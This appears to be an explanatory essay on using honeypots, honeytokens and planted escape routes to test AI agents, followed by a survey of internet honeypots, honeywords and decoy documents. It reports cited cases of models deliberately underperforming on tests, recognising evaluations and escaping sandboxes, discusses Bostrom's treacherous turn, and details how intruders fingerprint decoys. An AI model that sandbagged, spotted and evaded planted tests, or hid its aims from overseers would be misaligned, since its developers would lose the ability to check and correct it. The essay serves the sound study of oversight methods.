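# Honeypots for AI agents: whether planted escape routes reveal dangerous capabilities and intentions

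## What a planted opportunity is and what it can show

A planted opportunity is bait that testers put before an AI agent to see whether the agent takes it. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a company server that has stopped saving its backups. It works in a closed-off environment, with access to a few folders and no internet. Partway through, it finds a gap in these restrictions through which it could reach a password that would let it finish in a minute. Nobody has told the agent to fetch the password or said that it may. The testers created the gap, put the password there and are recording what the agent does.

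*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that follows this pattern at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers use such tests to infer, from what an agent does with the bait, what it can do and would do when nobody is testing it. The inference is much stronger when the agent takes the bait than when it doesn't.

An agent here is a language model that acts through software by running commands, editing code and calling other programs, often over many steps with little supervision. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. A honeypot is a decoy system or situation with no legitimate use, so anyone who engages with it reveals themselves. A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy item, such as a false password, key or file, that raises an alarm when someone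 uses it. The password in the example could be one. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) uses honeytokens to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes.

### From computer security to Bostrom's tripwires

The practice is older than the term "honeypot". A US federal standard of 1976, FIPS 39, defines "entrapment" as "the deliberate planting of apparent flaws in a system" to detect break-ins or to confuse an intruder about which flaws to exploit. Clifford Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989) describes how Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, invented documents about missile defence to keep an intruder connected long enough for a trace. In January 1991 Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories noticed someone trying to copy a password file. He and his colleagues built a sealed-off environment for the intruder and watched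 for several months.

A honeypot is useful because nobody has an honest reason to touch it. Ordinary monitoring has to pick a few hostile actions out of many normal ones, but a decoy has no normal traffic, so any contact is worth investigating. In practice, decoys can still cause false alarms and miss intruders. Employees wander into decoys because the security team hasn't told them about them, sometimes deliberately, since the thief may be an insider. Intruders also learn to recognise decoys by how they differ from the real thing, which security researchers call fingerprinting.

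Police have used the method in a way closer to the AI case. In March 2023 Britain's National Crime Agency disclosed that it had set up fake websites offering denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim's site offline by flooding it with traffic, and had collected information on people who tried to use the sites. The agency was finding out who would order an attack if someone offered one, and these people had not broken into anything.

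In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) applied the idea to AI with what he called tripwires. These are mechanisms that run diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut the system down if they find signs of dangerous activity. The word now covers any check, including bait, that raises an alarm or stops a system when a set condition is met. Bostrom sorts tripwires by what they monitor. Some watch behaviour, such as attempts to escape containment. Others test ability at frequent intervals, so that the developers can pause a system if its skills rise unexpectedly fast. Others inspect the AI's internal processes, for instance for changes in how it represents its own goals.

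Designers can add bait to make these tests more stringent. Bostrom describes "honeypots" that tempt a malfunctioning AI into "some easily observable violation". In his example, designers who intended an AI not to want internet access install a fake Ethernet port, which he calls the "Ethernet port of Eden". The port leads to a shutdown switch, and the designers see whether the AI tries to use the port.

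Bostrom writes little else about bait in the book. He recommends tripwires as an extra safeguard during development, but doubts that they could constrain a full superintelligence, which might find ways to subvert anything humans devised. In his proposal, the designers first write down how they expect the system to behave, and the tripwires respond to departures from that. The AI in his example should have no wish for the internet, so an attempt to use an Ethernet port is a clear violation. The same attempt by a present-day coding agent is ambiguous, because the agent may need the network to download software or read documentation.

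### What the agent's response shows

An agent that goes through the gap must have noticed it, had the skill to get through, and been willing to. This is about the strongest evidence of ability possible, because an agent cannot fake a success. It is weaker evidence of willingness than it seems, because the agent may have misread where the boundary lay, or assumed that permission to do the job covered whatever the job needed. It may even have recognised a test and concluded that nothing real was at stake. This is one reason O'Rahilly and Kaviani count misaligned behaviour separately from merely reaching outside the sandbox.

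An agent that leaves the gap alone is harder to read, and at least three explanations compete.

- The agent was unable: it never noticed the gap, or noticed and could not get through.
- The agent was unwilling: it saw the way out, could have used it, and held back.
- The agent recognised the trap, and held back for that reason.

An agent may leave a planted opportunity alone because it is unable to use it, recognises the trap, or is unwilling. Testers hope the agent was unwilling, but the recording may look the same in all three cases. If the agent was unable, the next and more capable model may succeed. If it recognised the trap, its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opening. Even apparent unwillingness can mislead, because an agent that could easily finish the job without the planted password had no temptation to resist, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of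 what it would do when stuck.

There is some evidence that agents can learn a lot from inside a sandbox. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into a sandbox on their own research platform. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place. Working out who runs the sandbox is different from spotting a particular trap in it, but an agent that knows a testing institute is running it has a strong hint that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether stated or only internal, evaluation awareness, and they have ways of measuring it.

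### Capability and propensity

The competing explanations rest on a distinction between capability and propensity that applies to all testing of AI systems. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does something when it has the chance and nobody has told it to. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, makes nearly the same distinction between what a model can do and whether it will behave as intended.

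AISI built SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of 18 scenarios that test whether agents can break out of containers, a common kind of sandbox. Each container runs inside a second, hardened machine, so an agent that gets out remains cut off from real infrastructure. A high score shows that an agent can escape, but not whether it would do so unasked. O'Rahilly and Kaviani test that second question, and describe their work as a move from "can it escape" to "will it?".

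A planted opportunity measures propensity only in agents that have the capability to take it. The share of runs in which an agent takes the bait is the share in which it was able to, multiplied by the share of those in which it was also willing. An agent that takes the bait in 5% of runs may have been able to every time and willing 5% of the time, or able to in only 10% of runs and willing in half of those. The second agent is far more worrying, but its lack of skill hides this. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by making the escape route easy, so that nearly every agent is able to take it and the remaining variation mostly reflects willingness. However, a gap that any agent can find is also more likely to look planted.

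Some honeypots do not involve escape. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) place honeypots in coding tasks at Google and test whether models pursue instrumental goals when they get the opportunity. Instrumental goals, such as gaining access or avoiding oversight, are steps towards many other goals. *AutoHoney*, a paper on generating such tests automatically, defines honeypots as realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal. Both papers test for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users did not intend.

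A model that recognises a test can spoil a propensity result, so it makes sense to measure that ability separately. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and tested their propensity to sabotage safety research. They also analysed whether the models could distinguish an evaluation from real deployment, and whether they tended to do so unprompted, since a model may have the ability without often using it.

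Propensity is how often an agent does something, and intention is one possible explanation for that frequency. If the agent took the password in 40 runs out of 1,000, concluding that it meant to get around its limits would take further evidence, such as reasoning it wrote down beforehand or a later attempt to hide what it had done.

Capability tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. CSIS describes a case from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. A model taking a chemistry test found a note saying it would not be deployed if it performed too well, and reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. A low score can therefore reflect either inability or concealment. If testers use a low score to explain why a model ignored a planted opportunity, they may be relying on a result that the model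 deliberately lowered.

### How many alarms are correct

Even when agents take the bait, most of the alarms may be false. Suppose a developer watches 1,000 runs of an agent, and the agent has bad intent in 10 of them. The bait has a detection rate of 60%, so it catches 6 of those runs. The agent also takes the bait in 2% of the other 990 runs, or about 20, because it is confused, overeager or careless. These false positives outnumber the 6 correct alarms.

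| Invented example | Alarm | No alarm | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad intent | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No bad intent | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| All runs | about 26 | about 974 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 6 out of about 26, or 23%. More than three alarms in four point at an agent that meant no harm, although a false-positive rate of 2% sounds low. There are simply so many more innocent runs for the 2% to apply to. In symbols, with *b* for the share of runs with bad intent, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

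precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The formula also shows which improvements would raise precision most. If the bait caught every offender, raising *d* from 60% to 100%, precision would rise only to about 34%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.2%, would raise it to about 75%. If bad intent occurred in 1 run out of 1,000 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, precision would drop to about 3%. Nobody knows the real value of *b* for any AI agent, so nobody can calculate precision from a detection rate alone.

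The alarm is still useful. It raises the chance that a given run involved bad intent from 1% to 23%, and a person can then investigate. A quiet run changes the estimate much less. Of the roughly 974 quiet runs, 4 involved bad intent, so the chance falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Untouched bait in a single run is therefore only weak evidence that the agent had no bad intent, and a developer who wants reassurance needs a great many runs.

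Nobody has an honest reason to touch a traditional honeypot, which was an argument for a very small *f*. That argument is often somewhat weaker for bait aimed at AI agents. When testers put something outside the sandbox that would help with the task, they give the agent an honest motive as well as a dishonest one, so an agent that is only trying to be helpful may try to get it.

### What zero alarms allow one to conclude

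An agent that has 300 chances to take the bait and takes none might still take it in a later trial. If it takes the bait with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance that it never does so in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that chance is 4.9%, so an agent with a rate of 1% or more would take the bait at least once in about 95% or more of such tests. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials in which the agent never takes the bait, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

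The bound is looser than people tend to think. An agent that takes the bait once in 200 trials on average would still go 300 trials without taking it about 22% of the time. A tester needs around 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and an agent in wide use may face more opportunities than that in a day.

The trials must also be independent. Repeating one scenario 300 times tests that scenario thoroughly, but if something about it happens to discourage the agent from taking the planted opportunity, all 300 trials share the defect. A tester who runs ten scenarios thirty times each may learn little more about an eleventh than one who runs each once.

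Recognition is a worse problem, because the bound applies only to the rate at which the agent takes bait *in the test*. Let *r* be the share of trials in which the agent recognises the bait and holds back for that reason, and *q* the rate at which it would take an opportunity it believed to be real. The observed rate is then (1 − *r*)*q*, and 300 clean trials show only that this product is below about 1%. If *r* is zero, *q* is also below about 1%. If the agent recognises the bait and holds back in nine trials out of ten, *q* could be as high as 10%. If it does so in every trial, the trials put no limit on *q*, however many are run.

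Even that is generous, because it assumes that whether an agent recognises the trap is unrelated to whether it would be willing to take the opportunity. An agent with something to hide has more reason to look for traps, in which case recognition will be most common in the runs that matter. Apollo Research said of its own scheming tests that it expects the most capable models to recognise evaluations increasingly often, and that this makes the evaluations less useful.

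### The treacherous turn

Bostrom stated the extreme case in *Superintelligence*, about twenty pages before he recommends honeypots. He argues against the plan of watching an AI in a sandbox and releasing it once it has behaved well for long enough, because both friendly and unfriendly systems would have reason to behave well there. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would understand that cooperating for now best serves its goals, and it would reveal its real aims only when humans could no longer stop it. He calls this moment the treacherous turn. The same reasoning applies to tests of ability, since such a system might under-report its progress or deliberately fail the harder tests.

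In the arithmetic above, *r* is 100% for the one system that the test most needs to catch. A decline in bait-taking from each model to the next does not help either, because we would expect it both if models were becoming safer and if they were getting better at spotting bait. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter machines cause fewer accidents, so people infer from real data that smarter means safer.

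A less familiar version of the argument involves no deceit. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the AI can do that only by being useful and pleasant. Then it becomes intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Before that point, it would have passed a test without concealing anything. Its good behavior depended on not having thought of the electrodes, and a honeypot could have revealed this only by offering that option.

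The usual reply is that less capable systems may be caught earlier. To succeed at a treacherous turn, a system needs an unwelcome goal, an understanding that people are watching, the skill to tell bait from a real opportunity, and enough consistency to behave in every test. It may not acquire all of these at the same time. A system that acquires the goal before the skill will take bait, and do so clumsily. Bostrom partly allows for this when he writes of the "vulnerable moment" at which an unfriendly AI first forms the intention to hide its intentions, although he is discussing the inspection of an AI's internal processes, not bait.

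Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues apply a similar idea in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Their tests measure stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances), which are reasoning abilities they believe a model must have before it can scheme. As long as a model clearly lacks them, a developer has some grounds for ruling out harm from scheming, and for taking it at face value when the model leaves bait untouched.

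The evidence on how long that period lasts is mixed. When Apollo Research ran its scheming tests on newer models, the more capable ones showed more scheming behaviour. This fits the reply, since these models could scheme but were not yet able, or not inclined, to hide it from the testers. But Apollo also expects capable models to increasingly recognise evaluations, which suggests that the period is closing. The reply seems right about some generation of models, though it gives no way to tell from the bait alone when that generation has passed.

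It also assumes that someone acts when the AI is caught. Bostrom considers what happens when a tripwire fires in a project that is impatient to make progress. If the managers switch the system back on, or first make a token change that stops the alarm from going off on the next run, they have gained no safety, even though the tripwire worked as intended. The writer Kevin Kelly's answer to Bostrom, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, is therefore complacent. He says that engineers will simply reprogram an AI whose decisions people come to regret.

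## Internet honeypots and how often they are recognised

How much an owner can learn from an untouched honeypot depends on how often intruders recognise it. Researchers have published ways of recognising honeypots since 2005, and since 2018 several teams have scanned the internet for them and found tens of thousands. None of the teams knows how many it missed, so some of their percentages are easy to misread.

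### Low, medium and high interaction

Honeypots differ in how much of a real system they contain. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates a service and can do little else. Ziaie Tabari, Ou and Singhal (2021), in *What are Attackers after on IoT Devices?*, built one that imitates an internet-connected camera. It has a login page and six pages of controls, and it loops a few seconds of real video. A medium-interaction honeypot has some working functions, with restrictions that limit the harm an intruder can do. A high-interaction honeypot is usually one or more real machines. The security company Trend Micro built a fake factory with real industrial controllers for *Caught in the Act*, because it expected advanced attackers to check every small detail.

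More realistic honeypots are more expensive and riskier to run. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell et al., 2025), describes low-interaction decoys as safe and easy to set up but also easy to detect. High-interaction decoys are more convincing, but they take more work to run and give an intruder a real machine to misuse.

Any contact with a honeypot is suspicious, whatever level of interaction it offers, but not every visitor is an attacker. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, ran two copies of a decoy medical-imaging server for 324 days, one on a university network and one in a commercial cloud. The decoys logged 23,405 sessions, of which 4,998 remained after the researchers discarded connections that showed no sign of coming from medical-imaging software. The regular peaks in the university's log came from the university's own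 scanner. Bridges and colleagues describe another trial in which simple scanning scripts accounted for 99.2% of all honeypot activity.

### The 2021 scan

Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (*Gotta Catch 'Em All*, 2021) scanned 2.9 billion internet addresses for nine popular honeypot programs, in three rounds over six months. All nine are low- or medium-interaction, and together they imitate remote-login servers, websites, mail servers and industrial equipment. About 187 million of the addresses had a relevant service open.

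The researchers used two methods. In active probing, their software connected to each machine and compared its replies with the known behaviour of the nine programs, in up to seven stages. The passive method worked without contacting the machine, using data from Shodan and Censys, two search engines that continually scan the internet. With either method, the researchers labelled a machine a honeypot only if every relevant check agreed. They first tested their system on copies of all nine programs in their laboratory, and it recognised every one.

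On the internet they identified 21,855 honeypots. The third-party scan data alone revealed 7,410 of these, or 33.9%, while active probing revealed 100%. (The paper's detailed tables add up to 21,656, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.)

The 33.9% may be more worrying for anyone who runs a honeypot. An attacker who looks up an address in a search engine never contacts the decoy, so the owner has no record of the lookup. Probing the decoy is supposed to raise the alarm, although the owner would have to notice that one probe among thousands of routine scans.

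The 100% is the share of honeypots found in the study that active probing detected, not the share of all honeypots on the internet. It is 100% because the passive search found no honeypots that active probing had missed. If the internet really had 40,000 copies of these nine programs, active probing would have found about 55% of them, and the reported figure would still be 100%.

The researchers took the keywords for their passive search from the active stages, so the two searches were not independent. A decoy disguised well enough to escape one was likely to escape the other. The passive search's failure to turn up anything new is therefore weak evidence that the active stages missed little.

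The study also left out high-interaction honeypots, which Srinivasa and colleagues describe as too expensive to maintain and much less common. More than 260,000 other servers matched some but not all of the checks. The researchers think most of these are real machines with poor security, but some may be high-interaction honeypots, and the team could not legally log in to check. If even one in ten were high-interaction honeypots, they would outnumber all the decoys that the study identified. So high a proportion seems unlikely given what such systems cost, but the scan can't rule it out.

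It is harder to estimate how often real machines are mistaken for honeypots, because nobody has a list of the internet's real honeypots to check against. Srinivasa and colleagues compared the addresses of the honeypots they had identified with those of the most-visited websites, official software download servers and university mail servers, and found no overlap. They also wrote to 939 contact addresses, asking administrators to tell them if they had misidentified a real machine. No one had reported a mistake by the time they submitted the paper. This is only mildly reassuring, because administrators who didn't reply may have ignored the email rather than agreed with it.

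An earlier scan shows why the researchers wanted several checks to agree. Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, identified 7,605 honeypots, also across nine programs, with a method that needed only one packet of data per machine. Its equal error rate was 1.83%, which means that at one setting it wrongly flagged 1.83% of real machines and missed 1.83% of decoys. Srinivasa and colleagues counted 18.65 million machines offering SSH, a common remote-login service. Scanning them at that setting would wrongly flag about 340,000 real machines. A scan of the whole internet therefore needs a much stricter setting or more checks, and will miss more decoys as a result.

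### What Honeyscore gets wrong

An attacker doesn't need to build any of this, because Shodan offers a tool called Honeyscore. It scores an IP address from 0 to 1, where 1 means the machine is a honeypot. Shodan hasn't published how the tool works.

Rowe, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Creating Convincing Industrial-Control-System Honeypots*, tested the honeypot detector Honeyscore while running decoys that imitated parts of an electricity grid. When any score of 0.5 or more counted as a honeypot, Honeyscore had a precision of 70.3%, according to a summary by Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*. About three in ten of the machines it flagged were therefore real targets, which an attacker who trusted it would have passed over. It also failed to recognise the researchers' own decoys when the researchers ignored each site's history, as most users do. The 70.3% applies only to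 the mixture of machines in that study. Precision would be lower where decoys are rarer, just as alarms for bad intent become less reliable when bad intent is rare.

Honeyscore also misses honeypots. GasPot is a honeypot that imitates a fuel tank gauge. Landsborough and colleagues report that Zamiri-Gourabi and colleagues found 17 copies of it on the internet in 2019, and that Honeyscore detected only 9 of them. When Srinivasa and colleagues looked up the Honeyscore of every honeypot in their own collection, many scored 0.

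Even the researchers' side of the GasPot comparison is uncertain. Srinivasa and colleagues counted 965 GasPots two years later, nearly all of which first appeared in the second and third rounds of their scan. Someone may have set up hundreds of new ones in the meantime, the 2019 search may have missed many, or the later checks may have been picking up something else. Without a list of real GasPots, there is no way to tell which from the counts.

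### What gives a decoy away

The most common giveaway is unchanged default settings. About 98% of the honeypots in the 2021 scan used them. Of 3,174 copies of Cowrie, one of the most popular honeypot programs, only 17 were the latest version, although the developers had released fixes for some known giveaways. Owners in general are probably less careless than these figures suggest, because the scan looked largely for default replies and was less likely to find honeypots whose owners had changed them.

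Incomplete imitation is harder to fix. Honeypot programs borrow standard software components that behave slightly differently from the systems they imitate, a design Vetterl and Clayton call "fatally flawed". Other decoys send success messages for actions they have not performed. According to Bridges and colleagues, spammers were already exposing such decoys in 2004 with a commercial-style tool, Honeypot Hunter, because they needed machines that would actually relay their email.

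Decoys also turn up in implausible places. Industrial controllers belong in factories and power stations, so one in a commercial data centre is suspect, particularly if it also offers dozens of unrelated services. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) examined 1,612 fuel-gauge decoys that they had already identified from errors in the imitation. Location and the number of open services would have been enough to raise suspicion about 99.8% of them, and about 91.3% of 115 decoys imitating Siemens controllers.

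The percentages here are at least based on a set of decoys that the team had identified by other means. But owners who leave obvious errors in the imitation probably also rent the cheapest server available, so the percentages may be much lower for careful owners. Mladenov and colleagues accept that no method can find every honeypot.

### Newer counts

Mladenov and colleagues found about 140,000 internet addresses that appeared to belong to industrial control systems in April 2024, and judged 15% of them to be honeypots. By January 2025 the total was about 150,000 and the share had risen to 25%. The April share falls to about 10% if low-confidence cases are excluded. The team was able to check some of its classifications. Its method recognised both honeypots the team had set up, and a Dutch network operator confirmed that researchers had deliberately exposed four of the suspected machines.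 An energy company confirmed that a machine the team had judged to be real was real.

Earlier studies of industrial systems reported far smaller shares of decoys, from 0.1% in 2016 to 8% in 2020. One that reported 1% relied on Honeyscore. There may well be more decoys now, but some of the increase must come from better recognition, and the older studies probably counted many decoys as real equipment.

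In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues similarly removed 2,625 of 6,646 apparent medical-imaging servers, or 39%, as decoys or other noise. The noise includes network telescopes, which are blocks of addresses that record stray traffic, so honeypots make up only part of the 39%.

| Scan | What the researchers searched | Suspected decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Vetterl and Clayton, 2018 | The internet, for nine programs | 7,605 |
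| Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021 | 2.9 billion addresses, for nine programs | 21,855 |
| Mladenov and colleagues, April 2024 | About 140,000 apparent industrial systems | 20,342 (15%) |
| Mladenov and colleagues, January 2025 | About 150,000 apparent industrial systems | About 25% |
| Yaben and colleagues, January 2026 | 6,646 apparent medical-imaging servers | 2,625 (39%), with other noise |

The rows show that outsiders can identify thousands of decoys, year after year, long after researchers first published papers telling owners how recognisable the decoys were. They are not a trend, because each team looked for different things.

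### Language models in decoys

Since late 2022, researchers have tried to make cheap honeypots more convincing by having a language model write the replies. Bridges and colleagues reviewed this work up to October 2025 and found modest progress. In the trial dominated by scanning scripts, intruders who did more than scan entered an average of 5.83 commands on the best of the new honeypots, compared with 2.96 on an ordinary Cowrie honeypot.

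In one laboratory experiment, human experts often could not identify the simulated replies, but in another, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 replies from GPT-3.5 and found only 52% convincing. GPT-3.5 was already old when the survey came out, and current models would very likely do better.

A better language model still leaves some giveaways. It can write that a file has finished downloading, but there is no file, and an intruder who tries to run it will find out. It also can't hide how the machine behaves on the network, or reliably match the timing of a real system. Bridges and colleagues conclude that simulation alone still won't fool a skilled person and is unnecessary against simple scripts, which hardly process the replies. They think these decoys are best used against attackers that are language models. But researchers have also used a language model to find flaws in honeypots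 automatically, so attackers may benefit from the technology too.

### Who is left in the catch

Bridges and colleagues point out that when a visitor leaves a honeypot early, the owner of any honeypot can't tell from the log whether the visitor recognised the decoy or was only running a simple script.

Visitors from 131 addresses sent the medical-imaging decoys a basic message to check that the server was working. Only three sources went on to request patient records. They made 15 requests and received all 50 fake records each time. Yaben and colleagues infer that sophisticated intruders recognised the decoy and left. This is plausible, since both Shodan and the team's own filter had identified the two copies as honeypots. But the team's own survey of real servers also stopped after the basic message, to avoid touching patients' data, so a researcher taking the same precaution would look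 the same in the logs as an intruder who had recognised the decoy.

The three sources that went further are also ambiguous, because 12 of the 15 requests came from an academic institution that says on its website that it conducts only non-malicious scans.

If careful intruders do leave more often, the ones who remain are a biased sample. Suppose 100 intruders find a honeypot, 20 of them careful and 80 careless. The careful ones recognise it 90% of the time and the careless ones 10% of the time, and anyone who recognises it leaves. The honeypot then catches 2 careful intruders and 72 careless ones, so careful intruders are 20% of the visitors but less than 3% of those caught. An owner who relied on the log alone would conclude that skilled intruders were rare and that most intruders used crude methods.

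Adding more honeypots of the same kind would not reduce the bias. To correct for it, the owner would need to know how often each group recognises the decoy, but the log leaves out the people the owner would need to count. Tests of AI models can be biased in the same way.

Once one attacker recognises a honeypot, others who would not have spotted it themselves can also avoid it. Srinivasa and colleagues point out that attackers can put the addresses of known honeypots on a blocklist inside their malware, and that some malware already carries a list of addresses to avoid.

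Intruders' ability to recognise honeypots can help an owner who only wants to protect a network, because sophisticated groups are especially unlikely to attack a system they suspect is a honeypot. Landsborough and colleagues propose giving real machines some of the telltale signs of a decoy. An intruder who avoided everything suspicious would then avoid some real targets, although the owner would still have no record of who had stayed away.

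## Decoy files and false passwords: catches and false alarms

An internet honeypot is separate from the systems people work on, while decoy passwords and files sit among real ones. This makes both intruders and honest users more likely to come across the decoys. Researchers have measured how many intruders such decoys catch, and a few have also counted how often honest users set them off.

### Honeywords

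Websites usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that can't be directly reversed. A thief who steals the file can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. The thief can then log in as the user, and the login looks ordinary. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing several passwords for each account, only one of them real. The user doesn't know the false ones, called honeywords, so anyone who enters one has probably read the stolen file.

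The main server can't safely record which password is real, because a thief who stole the password file could have stolen that record too. Juels and Rivest put the record on a second, simpler server, the honeychecker, which stores only the position of each account's real password in the list. When someone enters any password on the list, the main server sends that password's position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if it doesn't match the stored one. A thief who broke into the honeychecker alone would get the positions but no passwords.

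Suppose an account has *k* passwords, and a thief who has recovered all of them picks one at random. Only one is real, so the chance of an alarm is:

(*k* − 1)/*k*

With *k* = 20, the value that Juels and Rivest recommend, the chance that a thief's guess sets off an alarm is 19/20, or 95%. Doubling the list to 40 raises it only to 97.5%. A thief who wants many accounts has much worse odds, since with *k* = 20 the chance of getting into two of them without an alarm is 0.25%.

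The formula assumes that the thief can't do better than a random pick. Juels and Rivest call a scheme "perfectly flat" if no thief can find the real password more than one time in *k*. A site can guarantee this by letting the computer choose at random which password on the list will be the real one, because the list then contains no clue. But people like to choose their own passwords, and their choices are often recognisable. Juels and Rivest's example is "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a physicist might well choose and a program that generates honeywords would hardly ever produce. The thief's best guess is the password with the highest ratio between the probability that the user would choose it and the probability that the program would generate it.

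*An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) shows how much a mismatch between real and false passwords can weaken the alarm. In one of its examples, a few passwords are very common and most are rare, as with real users, but the honeywords come from a generator that treats all passwords as equally likely. The site then needs 175 passwords per account to keep the best thief's success rate down to 20%. Under the simple formula, a list that long would raise an alarm 99.4% of the time, but the site gets one only 80% of the time. Part of the thief's success rate depends only on how real and false passwords differ and doesn't shrink as the list grows, so a site can't make up for a poor generator by adding honeywords. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) has since given an exact expression for the best possible thief's success rate.

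Both analyses concern a thief who knows which passwords people generally choose. Many thieves also know what this user chose elsewhere, because billions of stolen passwords are in circulation. Huang, Bauer and Reiter tested 22 ways of generating honeywords against such a thief in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023), using leaked passwords from about 196 million people, nearly half of whom reused passwords. With 19 honeywords per account, the best method missed 54% of thefts, compared with 5% for an ideal scheme.

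Averaged over all accounts, even that might be good enough against a thief who chose accounts at random. After trying ten, the thief would have about a 0.2% chance of having raised no alarm, and Juels and Rivest argue that a much weaker scheme, which caught a thief only one time in four, could reveal that someone had stolen the file. But a thief could instead choose accounts where a password on the list exactly matched one the thief already knew from another site, which was true of about 43% of accounts. For these accounts, even the best method missed at least 93% of attempts, and most methods missed nearly all. At 93%, a thief could enter ten such accounts with almost even odds of going unnoticed.

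Huang and colleagues also measured how often someone could set off a false alarm on purpose. They assumed this person hadn't stolen the file but knew the real password of one account, perhaps because it was their own. Given 1,000 attempts, this person succeeded more than 27% of the time against every method, and 89% of the time against the method that was best at catching thieves. Honeywords that closely resemble the real password are hard for a thief to rule out, but that resemblance also makes them easy to guess for anyone who knows the real one.

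A site can wait until someone has entered several honeywords before it raises the alarm. The methods that brought deliberate false alarms close to zero this way missed more than 81% of thefts. Increasing the number of honeywords to 99 per account made false alarms more common, and the best method still missed 47% of thefts.

These rates describe a determined prankster, so they are little help in estimating how often honest users would set off the alarm by accident. The obvious accident is a typing error, and Juels and Rivest suggest spacing the honeywords so that one wrong digit, or two swapped digits, can't turn the real password into a false one. They were more worried about how a site would respond to pranks. Any malicious user can cause chaos if a single honeyword makes the site reset everyone's password, but a real theft can go unnoticed if the site gets used to ignoring such alarms.

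### Decoy documents

Decoy files raise the problem of honest accidents more directly, because a computer's owner sees them every day. In a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012), Ben Salem tested them against masqueraders, people who use someone else's computer or account without permission. Ben Salem and Sal Stolfo, the thesis adviser, had already published the work as *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). The decoys looked like tax forms, medical records and card statements. Each carried a hidden mark, and software on the computer raised an alarm whenever a person or program read, copied or compressed a marked file.

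In the first study, 52 computer science students put decoys on their own computers, then used the computers normally for about a week. They were split into four groups of 13, and each student placed 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys, depending on the group. The students chose the folders and file names themselves, which could have helped them remember which files to avoid. For example, one student who knew nobody called Sylvia named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf".

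In the second study, 40 volunteers played intruders looking for information to steal. They searched a laboratory computer with more than 100,000 files and weren't told that some were decoys. All 40 opened at least one decoy, 17 of them within a minute and 10 more within two minutes. The slowest took about ten minutes.

| Decoys | Accidental touches by 13 owners in about a week | Touches per owner | Intruders caught, out of 10 | Average time to first touch |
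|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.15 | 10 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 0.46 | 10 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 0.69 | 10 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 1.85 | 10 | 1.3 minutes |

Forty catches out of 40 is impressive, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the same calculation as for an agent that never takes the bait. The result also applies only to people who don't suspect a trap. Ben Salem left the study of intruders who knew about the decoys for later work.

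The owners' touches rose twelvefold while the number of decoys rose fourfold, and Ben Salem concludes that interference grows faster than the number of decoys. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the last group, in which one student made nine of the 24 touches. Without that student, the average would be 1.25 per owner, still well above the 0.69 for 30 decoys, but groups of 13 are too small to confirm the pattern. Ben Salem recommends 20 decoys as the best compromise. Using 20 instead of 10 caught intruders about two minutes sooner, and using more than 20 caused more false alarms without catching intruders any faster.

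The location of the decoys mattered more than their number. Intruders found 88% of the decoys they opened by browsing through folders, without a search tool. The three decoys they were most likely to open were all in folders on the desktop. One of these, a copy of medical test results, attracted more intruders than some financial documents in less visible places, although the intruders were mostly looking for financial information. Nine of the 40 locations attracted no intruders.

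Decoys that caught more intruders also caused more false alarms to some extent, as one would expect, since a conspicuous file is conspicuous to its owner too. The downloads folder, which people use constantly, had the most false alarms. But some locations did well on both counts, including one where 28 of the 40 intruders opened a decoy and no owner touched one. Others caused several false alarms and caught nobody. A well-placed decoy can catch intruders without disturbing the owner because the owner knows the computer and goes straight to the files that matter, while an intruder has to look around. The comparison is rough because the owners used their own 52 computers, while the intruders all used a single laboratory machine.

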